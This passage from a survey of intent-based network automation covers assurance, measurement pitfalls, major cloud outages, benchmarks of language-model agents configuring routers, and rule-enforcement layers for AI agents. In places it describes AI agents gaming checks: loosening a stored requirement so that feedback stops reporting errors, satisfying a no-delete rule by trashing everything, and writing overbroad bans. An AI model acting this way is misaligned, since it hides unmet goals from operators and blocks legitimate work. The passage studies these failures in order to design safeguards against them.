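Both measures start from existing configuration lines, so the hospital could cover every line without having decided what should happen to a video consultation when the direct link fails.

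## Checking that the goal stays met in operation

The hospital's verified video delay of 8 ms leaves out time spent in queues. Suppose the hospital adds consultations every month until packets wait 3 ms at busy times. Video then takes 11 ms, over the 10 ms limit. Nobody has changed the configuration, so verifying it again would still give 8 ms, and someone has to measure the delay to find the problem.

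Assurance includes detecting drift, which happens when a network that once met its intent stops meeting it. Clemm and colleagues also count it as drift when the network still meets the intent but less well than before. They stress that intent stays in force until someone withdraws it, so it isn't something to "set and forget".

If the inner control loop finds a delay of 11 ms, it might let video packets go to the front of the queue. It then has to measure again, because a correction can fail or make things worse. For example, moving video to the path through the firewall site would avoid the queue but raise the delay to 12 ms. Clemm and colleagues also want the software to judge how serious the drift is and to notice when it is about to happen, so that the hospital could act at 9.5 ms instead of waiting for 11 ms.

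### Health scores

A device can accept a configuration without the service working. In *Service Assurance for Intent-Based Networking Architecture* (RFC 9417), Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues address this by breaking each service into the components it depends on and arranging them in a graph. The hospital's video service might depend on a connection between the wards and the data centre, which depends on the W–D link. That link depends on a port at each end, and each port depends on a router. Access to patient records relies on some of the same components, so software needs to assess those only once.

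Monitoring programs collect measurements from the devices and give each component a score from 0 (broken) to 100 (working as expected), or −1 if they can't compute one. Any score below 100 must come with at least one symptom, such as a port with a high error rate. Some dependencies lower the score of whatever relies on them, while others pass on only their symptoms. An engineer can follow the dependency graph down from a failing service to a likely cause, or up from a failing cable to the services it affects. The scores also go back as feedback to the software that configures the services.

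Claise and colleagues let whoever builds the system decide exactly what a score means. If video depends on four components that score 100, 100, 100 and 0, software that averages them reports 75, while software that takes the lowest reports 0. A score of 75 seems fair if the broken component is a spare link, but 0 seems fairer if it is the video server, because then nobody can hold a video consultation.

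A score of 100 can also mislead. Unless someone supplies the intent, the software infers a service's purpose from the configuration engineers have loaded onto the devices. If the hospital's engineers forgot the rule against guests, the graph would contain nothing about keeping guests out, and access to records would score 100 even while guests were reading them. Claise and colleagues let engineers add such an intent to the graph by hand, so the hospital could close this gap if someone remembered the requirement.

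Monitoring can also miss faults during maintenance. When an engineer flags a router as under maintenance, the software suppresses all the router's other symptoms and those of the components that depend on it. This prevents many false alarms but also hides any unrelated fault on the same router. Circular dependencies can leave a service with no score. If one engineer decides that a link depends on its port, and another decides that the port depends on the link, the simplest version of the design doesn't monitor the newly added service until they agree.

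### Means, percentiles and time windows

Suppose another hospital, with a slightly shorter cable, has the same 10 ms limit for video, and its engineers check the mean. If 95% of packets take 7.5 ms and 5% take 37.5 ms, the mean is

0.95 × 7.5 + 0.05 × 37.5 = 7.125 + 1.875 = 9 ms

The network meets the target even though one packet in twenty arrives 27.5 ms over the delay limit. The doctors wanted video that works, so the engineers set a limit on delay, but the monitoring software checked a weaker requirement than either.

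A percentile is often better. The 95th percentile is the smallest delay that at least 95% of packets don't exceed. Here it is 7.5 ms, so a target for the 95th percentile would also pass, but one for the 99th percentile, which is 37.5 ms, would fail. The right choice depends on how many late packets the video software can conceal, which someone has to find out.

The time window matters because the same share of late packets can have very different effects. If packets arrive at a steady rate for an hour and 5% are late, the late ones could be scattered evenly or fill three whole minutes.

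| Measure | Late packets scattered | Late packets in three whole minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the hour | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| 95th percentile over the hour | 7.5 ms | 7.5 ms |
| 99th percentile over the hour | 37.5 ms | 37.5 ms |
| Highest one-minute mean | 9 ms | 37.5 ms |

None of the hourly figures shows whether the picture was slightly rough or the consultation broke down for three minutes. A breakdown is even harder to detect over a longer window. If those three minutes are the only bad ones that day, they make up about 0.2% of the day's packets, and the daily 99th percentile falls to 7.5 ms.

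Lost packets have no delay to measure. If a router dropped the slow 5% instead of delivering them late, the mean and every percentile would be 7.5 ms, so a loop with only a delay target could meet it by throwing packets away. Engineers can prevent this by counting a lost packet as a late one.

The check also depends on where and how delay is measured. A probe between two routers misses any delay on the ward's Wi-Fi. Measuring delay in one direction requires synchronised clocks at both ends, so engineers may measure the round trip and halve it instead. If the first hospital's video went out over the direct link in 8 ms and came back through the firewall site in 12 ms, half the round trip would be 10 ms, and the check would pass even though the return path breaks the limit.

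Google Cloud (2026) describes a case of measuring in the wrong place, at a data centre in its London region. The site normally had two electricity feeds, A and B, but engineers had opened the circuit breaker on B for repairs. On 20 October a cable fault cut off A. The controller responsible for starting the generators correctly detected voltage on B, but its sensors were on the supplier's side of the open breaker, which kept the electricity from reaching the building. The controller therefore treated the site as powered, left the generators off, and blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely. A backup controller didn't help because it ran the same logic on the same sensors. The batteries ran out within minutes, and restoring most customers' services took about six hours.

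### Evidence that an AI agent has finished

When an AI agent configures a network, its record of successful commands shows only that the devices accepted them, not that the network meets its goal. Success is even harder to confirm when several agents share the work and each can see and change only part of the network, a restriction that limits the damage any one agent can do. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a September 2026 prototype in which agents can't declare their own success.

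Each task has a "completion contract", a list of the observations that would establish the result. The contract specifies which router to query, the exact query, what answer counts as success and when an answer is too old. For example, confirming that two routers recognise each other as neighbours requires an observation from each. Ordinary software, which the agents can't alter, collects the answers and labels each with its source and a counter. Every successful configuration command raises the counter, which invalidates answers labelled with a lower number.

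Zhang and colleagues recorded the commands from 45 agent runs and replayed them on fresh copies of small test networks. A separate evaluator found that 32 of the 45 runs reached the required state. A method that judged only from records of the executed commands couldn't confirm any of the 32 successes and rejected all 45 runs. EvidenceNet, which took observations after the changes, agreed with the evaluator on every run. The records-only method had no such observations, so the comparison shows the value of observing the network after changes, but not that EvidenceNet's way of observing it is better than another.

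The next test used 27 cases in which the researchers took observations from the wrong router, swapped one record for another, or kept old observations after introducing a fault. A method that considered only the content of the observations accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules about source and age rejected them all without using a language model.

EvidenceNet also has a language model read the evidence. To test this step, Zhang and colleagues made 24 altered evidence files with defects that the fixed rules didn't cover, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output. Two verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 and gave the same answers in a repeat test. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six unaltered files.

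The checker's perfect score was predictable, because the researchers planted the defects and wrote the checker's rules to detect those four kinds. The verifiers' failure is more informative, though both used lightweight models and a stronger one might have noticed more. The study covers six tasks on small networks with one type of router software. It supports using a rule for any defect that engineers can define exactly, but it doesn't show how to catch defects they haven't thought of.

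The agents could also use the evidence to make repairs. With one attempt allowed, they fixed all three planted faults in each of three trials. But every time, they sent commands to all three routers even though only one was faulty. EvidenceNet also queries routers one after another, so two answers can each be true when collected even if they were never both true at the same moment.

### What the automation did in four outages

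On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains that a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down all its connections instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The outage then got worse because Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, were programmed to withdraw their own routes from the Internet automatically if they couldn't reach the data centres. That makes sense when one site has lost its connection and others can take over. This time every site had lost its connection, so they all withdrew their routes, and the rest of the Internet couldn't find Facebook's servers.

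The engineers couldn't log in remotely because the emergency network was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. They had to travel to the data centres, where protections against intruders slowed them down. Even then, they brought services back gradually because power use at individual sites had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden surge could have caused more failures.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on its outage of 12 June that year. Google has a program that checks each request to its cloud services against policies such as usage quotas. In May, engineers added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. Every stage of the release passed because no policy yet used the new code. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed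 in every region when it read the blanks. The new code had no error handling for them and no switch for enabling it gradually.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on. Google's public status page was also down, so Google first notified customers about an hour after the crashes began.

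Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses software to update the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services need. One program writes plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of another program apply the newest plan. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this system failed on the night of 19 October 2025. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then had long delays in applying it. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, without repeating the check. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which removed the service's main regional address.

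The check had passed, but its result was out of date by the time it mattered. EvidenceNet guards against this by rerunning its check immediately before it accepts a task as complete. At AWS, the deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair, and engineers needed over two and a half hours to restore them by hand. The software that manages AWS's servers then had so many servers to register again that attempts timed out before they finished, and the engineers had no established procedure for this.

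Later that morning, another loop began removing healthy equipment. AWS was putting new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so health checks alternated between failing and passing. Each failure removed capacity from customers' applications. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal.

A comparable failure followed in 2026 at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their own address prefixes to the Internet. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task meant to remove prefixes awaiting deletion. The task left the relevant parameter in its query empty, and the server returned every customer's prefixes. The task deleted about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it 50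 minutes later. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running without a customer's request.

Comparing the network with its stored intent would not have caught this error, because the task changed Cloudflare's authoritative record of addresses and the network then followed that record correctly. Recovery took until late that evening because the same database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was doing. Engineers could not quickly return to an earlier version and had to rebuild the settings for about 300 prefixes. The task was itself part of a programme to replace risky manual work with safer automation.

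### Staged rollout, rollback and stopping the loop

Google's 2025 outage is the strongest case for staged rollout, because Google released the code in stages but the policy everywhere at once. Google has promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems. Cloudflare's outage shows the benefit, since three quarters of the prefixes of the affected type were spared only because the task processed them gradually.

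But a stage tests a change only if something in that stage uses it, and Google's faulty code went unused for two weeks. The delay can be much longer. McLeod (2026), in *Inside the 24 hours that broke Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft traced a day-long outage that November to a fix it had rolled out in July, which its failover systems then spread. Few operators would watch a new release for four months before moving it to the next stage.

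The case for rollback comes mainly from Cloudflare. Tuber and Trumic describe plans to save snapshots of the settings in use, separately from customers' requests, so that engineers can return to a working version almost immediately. Cloudflare later announced that it had finished its wider work on resilience, including safer configuration changes. AWS's outage shows that clean-up software must never delete the version in use. Rollback can't undo everything. AWS had correct DNS records again by 2:25 a.m., but the backlog caused problems for some of its services until the afternoon.

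To stop the loop, Google had prepared an off switch for its new code, and AWS ended the connection errors by disabling the automatic removal of capacity. AWS also turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. A person may take too long to notice a problem, so AWS and Cloudflare planned automatic limits. AWS will cap how much capacity one load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across servers) can remove after failed health checks, and Cloudflare will automatically halt changes that happen too fast or too widely.

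A similar limit might have kept some of Facebook's DNS servers reachable during the 2021 outage. Facebook's services would still have been down for users, but engineers might have kept access to some of their tools. The outage also suggests that the off switch and the way to reach it should not depend on the network that the loop controls.

An operator also has to decide what happens while a check is unavailable. Google plans to let requests through if its quota checks stop working, since a customer who briefly exceeds a quota does little harm. EvidenceNet instead does not accept a task as complete if any evidence is missing. The hospital would probably want Google's approach for limits on guests' download speeds and EvidenceNet's for the rule that keeps guests away from patient records.

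## How well language models translate network goals

The refinement tools of the 2000s couldn't process a request until an expert had drawn goal graphs or state charts for that kind of network. Lumi, the campus chatbot, needed labelled examples and its own small language. A large language model needs none of this. An operator can type a request in any wording, and the model will write router commands for it, even if the request leaves out something important.

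A command can look plausible and have valid syntax but still fail. For example, a command that turns on a routing protocol at one of a router's ports fails if the port has no address yet (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026, *NetAgentBench*). A device can also accept a command that does the wrong thing. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* compares two switch commands that differ by one character. The pair scores 0.933 out of 1 on a common measure of shared wording, but one command lets ten devices use a port and the other lets only one.

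Testing the switch's behaviour will expose an error if the operator asked for ten devices, but if the operator asked for "a few", no test of the switch can show whether ten was the right reading. A translation therefore needs four separate checks, for valid syntax, accepted commands, correct network behaviour and a correct reading of the request.

### GPT-4 with a checker in 2023

In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to translate a Cisco router's configuration into Juniper's format. In a separate task, they asked it to configure seven routers so that several Internet providers could each exchange traffic with a customer but not with each other. GPT-4's drafts looked promising but contained mistakes that the researchers thought would get an operator fired.

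Mondal and colleagues ran each draft through checking programs such as Batfish, turned the error reports into plain sentences and gave those back to GPT-4. The translation took about 20 of these automatic prompts and 2 written by a person, while the seven routers took 12 automatic prompts and 2 written by a person. The researchers pasted in the automatic prompts by hand because they couldn't yet call GPT-4 from a program. Both jobs ended with configurations that passed the checks. The paper reports the ratios of automatic to human prompts, 10 and 6, as a measure of saved effort. These ratios are a poor measure of quality, because a model that makes more correctable mistakes gets a higher ratio.

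Feedback didn't fix every error. One router had to refuse any route that carried at least one of four labels. GPT-4 put all four conditions into a single rule, which refuses only routes that carry all four labels. Batfish produced a counterexample, but GPT-4 didn't fix the rule until a person told it to write four separate rules. GPT-4 also did badly when it got the goal for the whole network at once, and kept switching between wrong strategies. It did better with separate instructions for each router, but the researchers had already refined the network goal into those instructions.

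NETBUDDY, a prototype described in *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly* (2023), had a similar design, but its developers still checked GPT-4's output and gave feedback by hand. NetConfEval, a benchmark from 2024, tested models on translating specifications, writing calls to network software and writing device commands. It mostly assessed written answers, so a model could not inspect a running network or repair its mistakes.

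### Agents on emulated networks in 2026

Newer benchmarks give the model a network to work on. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) contains 96 kinds of task built from manuals, tutorials and practice labs. Each has five versions with different addresses and settings, so that a memorised answer would help less. The agent works on emulated routers that run vendors' own software. It has up to 20 turns to read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait, and submit its work. Hidden tests then check the network's behaviour, such as which next hop a router has chosen.

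The researchers tested four models, each with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each row of the table covers 480 tasks.

| Model | Thinking | Tasks passed | Actions rejected | Submitted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.6% | 45.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 9.4% | 31.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 23.3% | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 42.1% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
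| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 65.6% | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 79.4% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 85.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 73.8% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the devices and the test environment rejected only about 2% of actions, but the agent failed 15% of the tasks without thinking and more with it. Thinking hurt partly because the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn when the interface allowed only one. After the error message, the agent submitted the task without having configured anything. Without thinking, the agent ran out of turns in 23.5% of runs, and the figures imply that about half of those networks already passed every test.

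In one successful run, a router accepted a command that undid the agent's earlier work. The agent had to treat traffic to three prefixes differently, which it did by adding penalties to route announcements. The penalty for the third prefix replaced the one for the first because both applied to the same port, and the router gave no error. The agent discovered the problem by looking up the routes, then moved the third penalty to another router.

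Some failures had little to do with knowledge of networks. In one task, the agent replaced the given addresses with its own addressing scheme, producing a reasonable network but not the one requested. The tests caught this because they checked for the original addresses. They are weaker on side effects, since Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. An agent could pass and still have leaked routes to a neighbour, the kind of fault that Alibaba's "others do not change" default is meant to catch.

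The results in *NetAgentBench*, from April 2026, are much worse. Twabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder on five tasks, allowing each run up to 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 completed 24% of its 75 runs, and the other three completed between 5% and 12%. GPT-5 succeeded 60% of the time on the easiest task, connecting four routers with a simple routing protocol, and 13% to 17% of the time on the harder tasks. The paper describes 25 runs per task, but these percentages fit 15, so each is based on few attempts.

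The benchmark's overall score gives equal weight to valid commands, correct final behaviour and whether the network still works after the agent's commands run a second time. The second run matters because software that corrects drift may reapply a configuration. In one example, four harmless-looking lines briefly silence all of a router's ports each time they run, which can break its connection to a neighbour. Because the three parts count equally, an agent can score 0.33 by issuing only valid commands that achieve nothing, and three of the four models averaged less than that.

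GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, so the gap between the benchmark scores may partly reflect newer models. The tasks and turn limits also differ, and the benchmarks tested no models in common. Models released since then may well score higher on both.

### Comparing a request with existing policies

*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, September 2026) treats translating a request and noticing that it violates an existing policy as separate tasks. Its benchmark has 2,224 synthetic examples based on campus, company and wide-area networks, 437 of them with violations. Translation was scored by how many words the model's policy shared with a reference answer. GPT-4o scored 0.13 out of 1 with instructions alone and 0.57 with relevant examples added to the prompt. An older neural network scored 0.60. GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 after fine-tuning (further training on examples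 of the task), though the paper's text gives 0.67. These scores don't measure how many policies were safe to apply, because a policy can closely match the reference and still be wrong, as with the two switch commands that differ by one character.

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 missed 57% of violations, while a much simpler classifier from Lumi missed about 6% but raised more false alarms. (The paper's summary gives 35–48% as the language models' miss rate, but a later section assigns that range to older methods.) The models often lacked facts about the network. For example, if one policy blocks the dormitories and a new request allows a particular machine, the wording doesn't show whether that machine is in a dormitory.

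Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system that makes the model look up such facts before it gives a verdict. The model can look up which machines belong to a group, which path their traffic takes and how much capacity a link has. For each model, the table gives the share of the 437 violations it missed (calculated from the paper's counts) and the number of false alarms.

| Model | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, full system | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, full system |
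|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 4% | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 12% | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 15% | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 19% | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 27% | 573 | 83 |

Four of the five models missed far fewer violations with the full system. Most of that improvement seems to come from simply having the facts. When the researchers put the raw network data into the prompt with step-by-step guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed only 5% of violations but raised 144 false alarms. Looking up facts one at a time mainly reduced the false alarms.

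Some of the "violations" are also debatable. In one example, a group has a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mb/s and a maximum of 60 Mb/s on a link that carries 50 Mb/s. The paper counts this as a conflict, but the link can deliver the guaranteed 40 Mb/s, and the group would just never reach its maximum. The full system's prompt includes the rule that makes this a conflict, so part of its advantage may come from knowing how the benchmark defines one.

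### Generate, check, then apply

By 2026 many researchers had settled on roughly the same design. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* sets out most of its steps, and *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) supplies a detailed version of the fourth:

1. The model turns the request into a structured policy, with fields such as source, destination and maximum delay.
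2. A program compares the policy with a schema, which lists the required fields and permitted values. If something is missing or malformed, the program sends the error to the model, which tries again.
3. Software looks for conflicts with policies already in force, and refers any that it can't resolve to the operator.
4. A checker applies the proposed configuration to a model or an emulated copy of the network. It reports failures in detail, and each becomes an instruction in the next prompt. For example, if two routers fail to connect, the prompt specifies the missing neighbour.
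5. Software applies the configuration to the real devices and checks that it took effect.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a division of labour in which the model handles ambiguity and drafts candidates, while conventional checking tools determine whether a candidate is correct. But those tools can check only what is expressed in formal terms.

Suppose the hospital's staff ask the system to "keep video delay under 20 ms", meaning the round trip, but the model writes a one-way limit of 20 ms. The software may then choose either the direct link, which takes 8 ms one way, or the path through the firewall site, which takes 12 ms. The round trip on the firewall path takes 24 ms, which exceeds the limit the staff meant.

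| Check | What it can catch | Does it catch this misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Missing or malformed fields | No, 20 ms is a valid limit |
| Device | Commands it can't carry out | No, the commands are valid |
| Conflict check | Clashes with existing policies | Only if another policy rules out the result |
| Network model or emulator | Impossible limits and wrong behaviour | No, 12 ms is within the written limit |
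| Person who reads the result | A result that nobody wanted | Yes, if the report gives the round trip |

In the opposite mistake, the staff mean 10 ms one way and the language model writes a round-trip limit of 10 ms. No path could meet that limit, because even the direct link takes 16 ms there and back. The network model would report the problem, and somebody would probably find the cause. Automatic checks catch a misreading when it is impossible to satisfy or contradicts something already written down.

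A language model that receives the feedback "no path meets this limit" might relax the limit to clear the error, which would hide the fact that the original requirement was not met. To prevent this, the software should let the model change the commands in response to feedback, but not the stored requirement unless the operator agrees.

### Whether disagreement reveals a misreading

Another approach is to have the model translate the same request several times and see whether the answers differ. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* measures the disagreement as

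U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

where K is the number of translations and p(c) is the share of them that produced configuration c. U is 0 if all the translations are identical and 1 if they are all different. If four out of five agree, U is about 0.31.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to write commands for one type of Juniper switch, and tested it on 198 requests, many of them deliberately vague. It produced exactly the right command about 20% of the time when given only the request, and about 67% of the time when also given a template of the command. When the model's answers disagreed more with each other, they tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was modest without the template, between −0.25 and −0.40. The answers were also far more consistent than they were accurate, so low disagreement did not guarantee a correct answer.

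Disagreement is still useful for deciding which translations a person should review first, and it can help locate the problem. Uncertainty about a value such as a port number tended to mean the request had left the value out, while uncertainty about a command's fixed words tended to mean the task itself was unclear. But the method can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. For example, U is 0 if all five translations wrongly treat 20 ms as a one-way limit.

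### Evidence across the field

*SoK*, the October 2026 survey of decision-making software in network control loops, covers 139 groups of related papers. It distinguishes checks of an output's format, its meaning for the task, and the network's final state. Of these groups, 133 report checking meaning, 71 format and 54 the final state, but only nine distinguish all three. The figure for final states is rough because the two researchers who classified most of the papers initially agreed on fewer than half of those cases.

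*Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) shows a similar gap in a table comparing nine earlier projects that applied language models to network configuration. The table lists only one, the 2023 work on GPT-4, as verifying configurations before deployment. Six of the others used emulation or simulation.

Speed is another weak point. Fifty of the groups in *SoK* claim that their software is fast enough for a control loop or time budget, but only four report a measurement that matches the claim. The survey's own experiment shows that meeting a time limit depends on how fast requests arrive. With software that takes half a second per decision, all 300 requests met a 10-second limit when they arrived one at a time. When about five arrived every second, none met it, because the software could handle only two per second and the queue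 kept growing.

The survey also tested Jev, a model that makes such decisions, on access policies with different numbers of requirements. Jev was right in 107 of 120 cases with four requirements, but in only 47 of 120 cases with 64 requirements. A conventional program that applied the full rules got every case right in less than a millisecond. In another test, Jev should have reported that none of the available routes was feasible, but it did so in only 4 of 120 cases. The survey recommends having the model interpret the request and leaving the calculation to a scheduler or solver once the requirements are formal.

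### What people still do

Meta also uses language-model agents to manage networks from stated intents, in a multi-agent system called Confucius that was presented at the SIGCOMM networking conference in 2025. But the benchmarks from 2026 ran on emulated or synthetic networks, and they leave out much of what makes a live network hard to change. Liu and colleagues don't cover rollback or networks with equipment from several vendors, and they think few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly.

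Research designs usually leave the riskiest decisions to people. Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026), in *IntAgent*, describe an agent for mobile networks that asks for human confirmation before making any change that could affect the network's state. The agent has a tool for checking whether an action is feasible and several safeguards against false assumptions. They report that it still hallucinated regularly, and think its small model, Llama 3.1 8B, may be the cause.

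In one of two demonstrations, an operator asked for a 20% higher data rate for a streaming service between 4:27 and 4:30 p.m. on weekdays. The agent raised the maximum rate allowed for the service's sessions at the right time, and the researchers count this as a success. That is a sensible reading of the request, but a higher maximum doesn't speed up the service if the link is already full. An operator who wanted viewers to get 20% more would have needed reserved capacity instead.

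### Common sense and silent choices

Supporters of language models can point out that older policy software failed on requests its designers hadn't anticipated. When Zhang and colleagues changed the mix of services mentioned in their test requests, the score of Lumi's conflict classifier fell from about 0.85 to 0.55, while their system stayed above 0.95. A language model trained on varied text can guess that a hospital's visitors use the guest Wi-Fi, even if nobody has entered that in a table.

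This common sense is uneven. In 2023, GPT-4 repeatedly misinterpreted the word "add". When asked to add a label to routes, it wrote a command that replaced all their existing labels, and Mondal and colleagues had to include a standing instruction to prevent this. Newer models may not make that mistake, but they still have to guess when the request doesn't contain the answer.

The older software's rigidity also helped catch missing details. If a request left out a required location, Lumi asked for it because Nile's grammar required one. A language model can fill the gap with something plausible, and the finished policy looks the same as one the operator specified in full. These guesses may become harder to notice as models improve, because more of them will be sensible and operators will have less reason to question them.

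One remedy for invented details is to have the model mark missing information with a placeholder. In the tests for *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, if a request to create a user account gives no name, the correct answer is a command with a placeholder for the name, and an invented name counts as an error. Software can easily refuse to apply a command that still contains a placeholder.

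Placeholders don't help when a word in the request has two meanings. The hospital's "visitors" might include a visiting surgeon who needs patient records. A policy that blocks everyone on the guest Wi-Fi has no empty field and passes every automatic check, but it locks the surgeon out. The model would have to recognise the second meaning and ask about it before writing the policy.

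## Which of these practices carry over to other AI agents

Suppose someone asks an AI agent with access to their mailbox to "clear out my old email, but keep anything important", and 6,000 of the messages are more than two years old. The request has the same sorts of gaps as the hospital's. It gives no age limit, "clear out" could mean archive or delete, and only the owner knows what is important. The hospital's network team could spend a week settling such details, but the owner probably wants to spend about a minute.

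### Limits, questions and judgement

Ordinary software can enforce part of the request as hard limits, whatever the agent decides. Two sensible limits are that the agent may never permanently delete anything and may move at most 200 messages before the owner reviews them.

A rule that blocks only the "delete permanently" command leaves a gap, because many mail services empty the trash automatically after a month or so. An agent could obey the rule by putting everything in the trash and still lose the messages. It is safer to state the outcome, which is that every message stays recoverable unless the owner agrees otherwise. A limit of 200 on what can be moved has to count messages, not commands, since one command can move a whole conversation. The limit also has to apply to the combined total for all agents working on the mailbox, or three of them could move 600 messages.

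At 200 messages per review, 6,000 messages need 30 reviews. If the owner spends two seconds on each subject line, the reviews will take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and most people would stop reading long before the end. The agent could instead group the messages by sender, so that the owner can approve a thousand shop newsletters at once.

The agent needs to ask about other details, such as what counts as old and which problem the owner has. If the mailbox is full, archiving may free no space, and the agent will need permission to delete something. If the owner just can't find anything in the inbox, archiving is enough.

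The agent has to judge which messages are "important", because a fixed definition would leave some out. A rule covering starred messages, contracts and tax papers, for example, would miss a two-line message from a father who has since died. A language model that has read the rest of the mailbox might identify that message as important. It will also make mistakes, but the limit on deletion means they can be undone.

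### Rules that software enforces

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for limits of this kind. Its rules closely resemble event-condition-action rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider. Separate software applies the rule before the action happens, so the rule doesn't rely on the model to follow it. Checks can use the agent's history, so a rule for the mailbox could count the messages moved since the last review and pause the agent at 200.

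Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the driving tests, vehicles obeyed the law in all eight scenarios.

The third agent wrote and ran code. According to the paper's category counts, it tried to run 422 programs in response to 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. That rate of false alarms is tolerable when someone is available to check them, but an agent working overnight would have stopped 58 times unnecessarily.

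Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were less reliable than hand-written ones. Asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule allowed pouring onto a list of things that can safely get wet, and it still blocked 96 dangerous cases. Asked to protect sensitive files, o1 tended to cover only the files named in its examples. The pouring rule was too broad and the file rule too narrow, and both requests were too vague to show where the limit should lie. In the driving tests, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

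### Turning a written policy into formal rules

Organisations often have long policies that nobody wants to encode by hand. The most common approach, according to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), is to put the policy's text in the prompt and rely on the model to apply it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, instead translate the text into Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Their system works in four steps:

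1. Software derives a schema from the agent's tools, so that rules can mention only actions and fields that exist.
2. A language model drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, its tools and the written policy.
3. Conventional analysis tools check the draft for errors of syntax, rules that contradict each other, and rules that have no effect.
4. Other language models judge whether the rules match the original text.

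Problems found in the last two steps go back to the model that drafts the rules. Once the rules are in use, a separate program applies them to every action and blocks the action if anything goes wrong with the check. Automated reasoning can establish that the rules are consistent, but unless a person reads them, the only check that they match what the policy's author meant is a model's assessment in step 4.

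Mondl and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of agents that work with medical records, using an invented policy of 88 rules. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues applied the new system's rules, which covered more of the policy, to recordings of earlier runs. The rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

They count this as a success because they were measuring how much of the policy the rules enforce, but for a hospital that wanted the records updated, it would be a serious failure. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change. A live agent might have met those conditions after a refusal and carried on, but a replay can't show that. Mondl and colleagues also warn, based on field testing, that overly narrow policies lead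 developers to turn the protection off entirely.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and stores no record of earlier ones. To enforce the limit of 200 messages, the surrounding software would have to count the messages and supply the total with every request. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

A rule can be valid and still never trigger. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against company policy and tests for this problem. The system breaks each rule into true-or-false questions about the contract, then alters contracts to violate the policy and confirms that the rule catches them. The mailbox's owner could run a similar test by having the agent try to move a 201st message in a test account.

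### Asking about a case where readings differ

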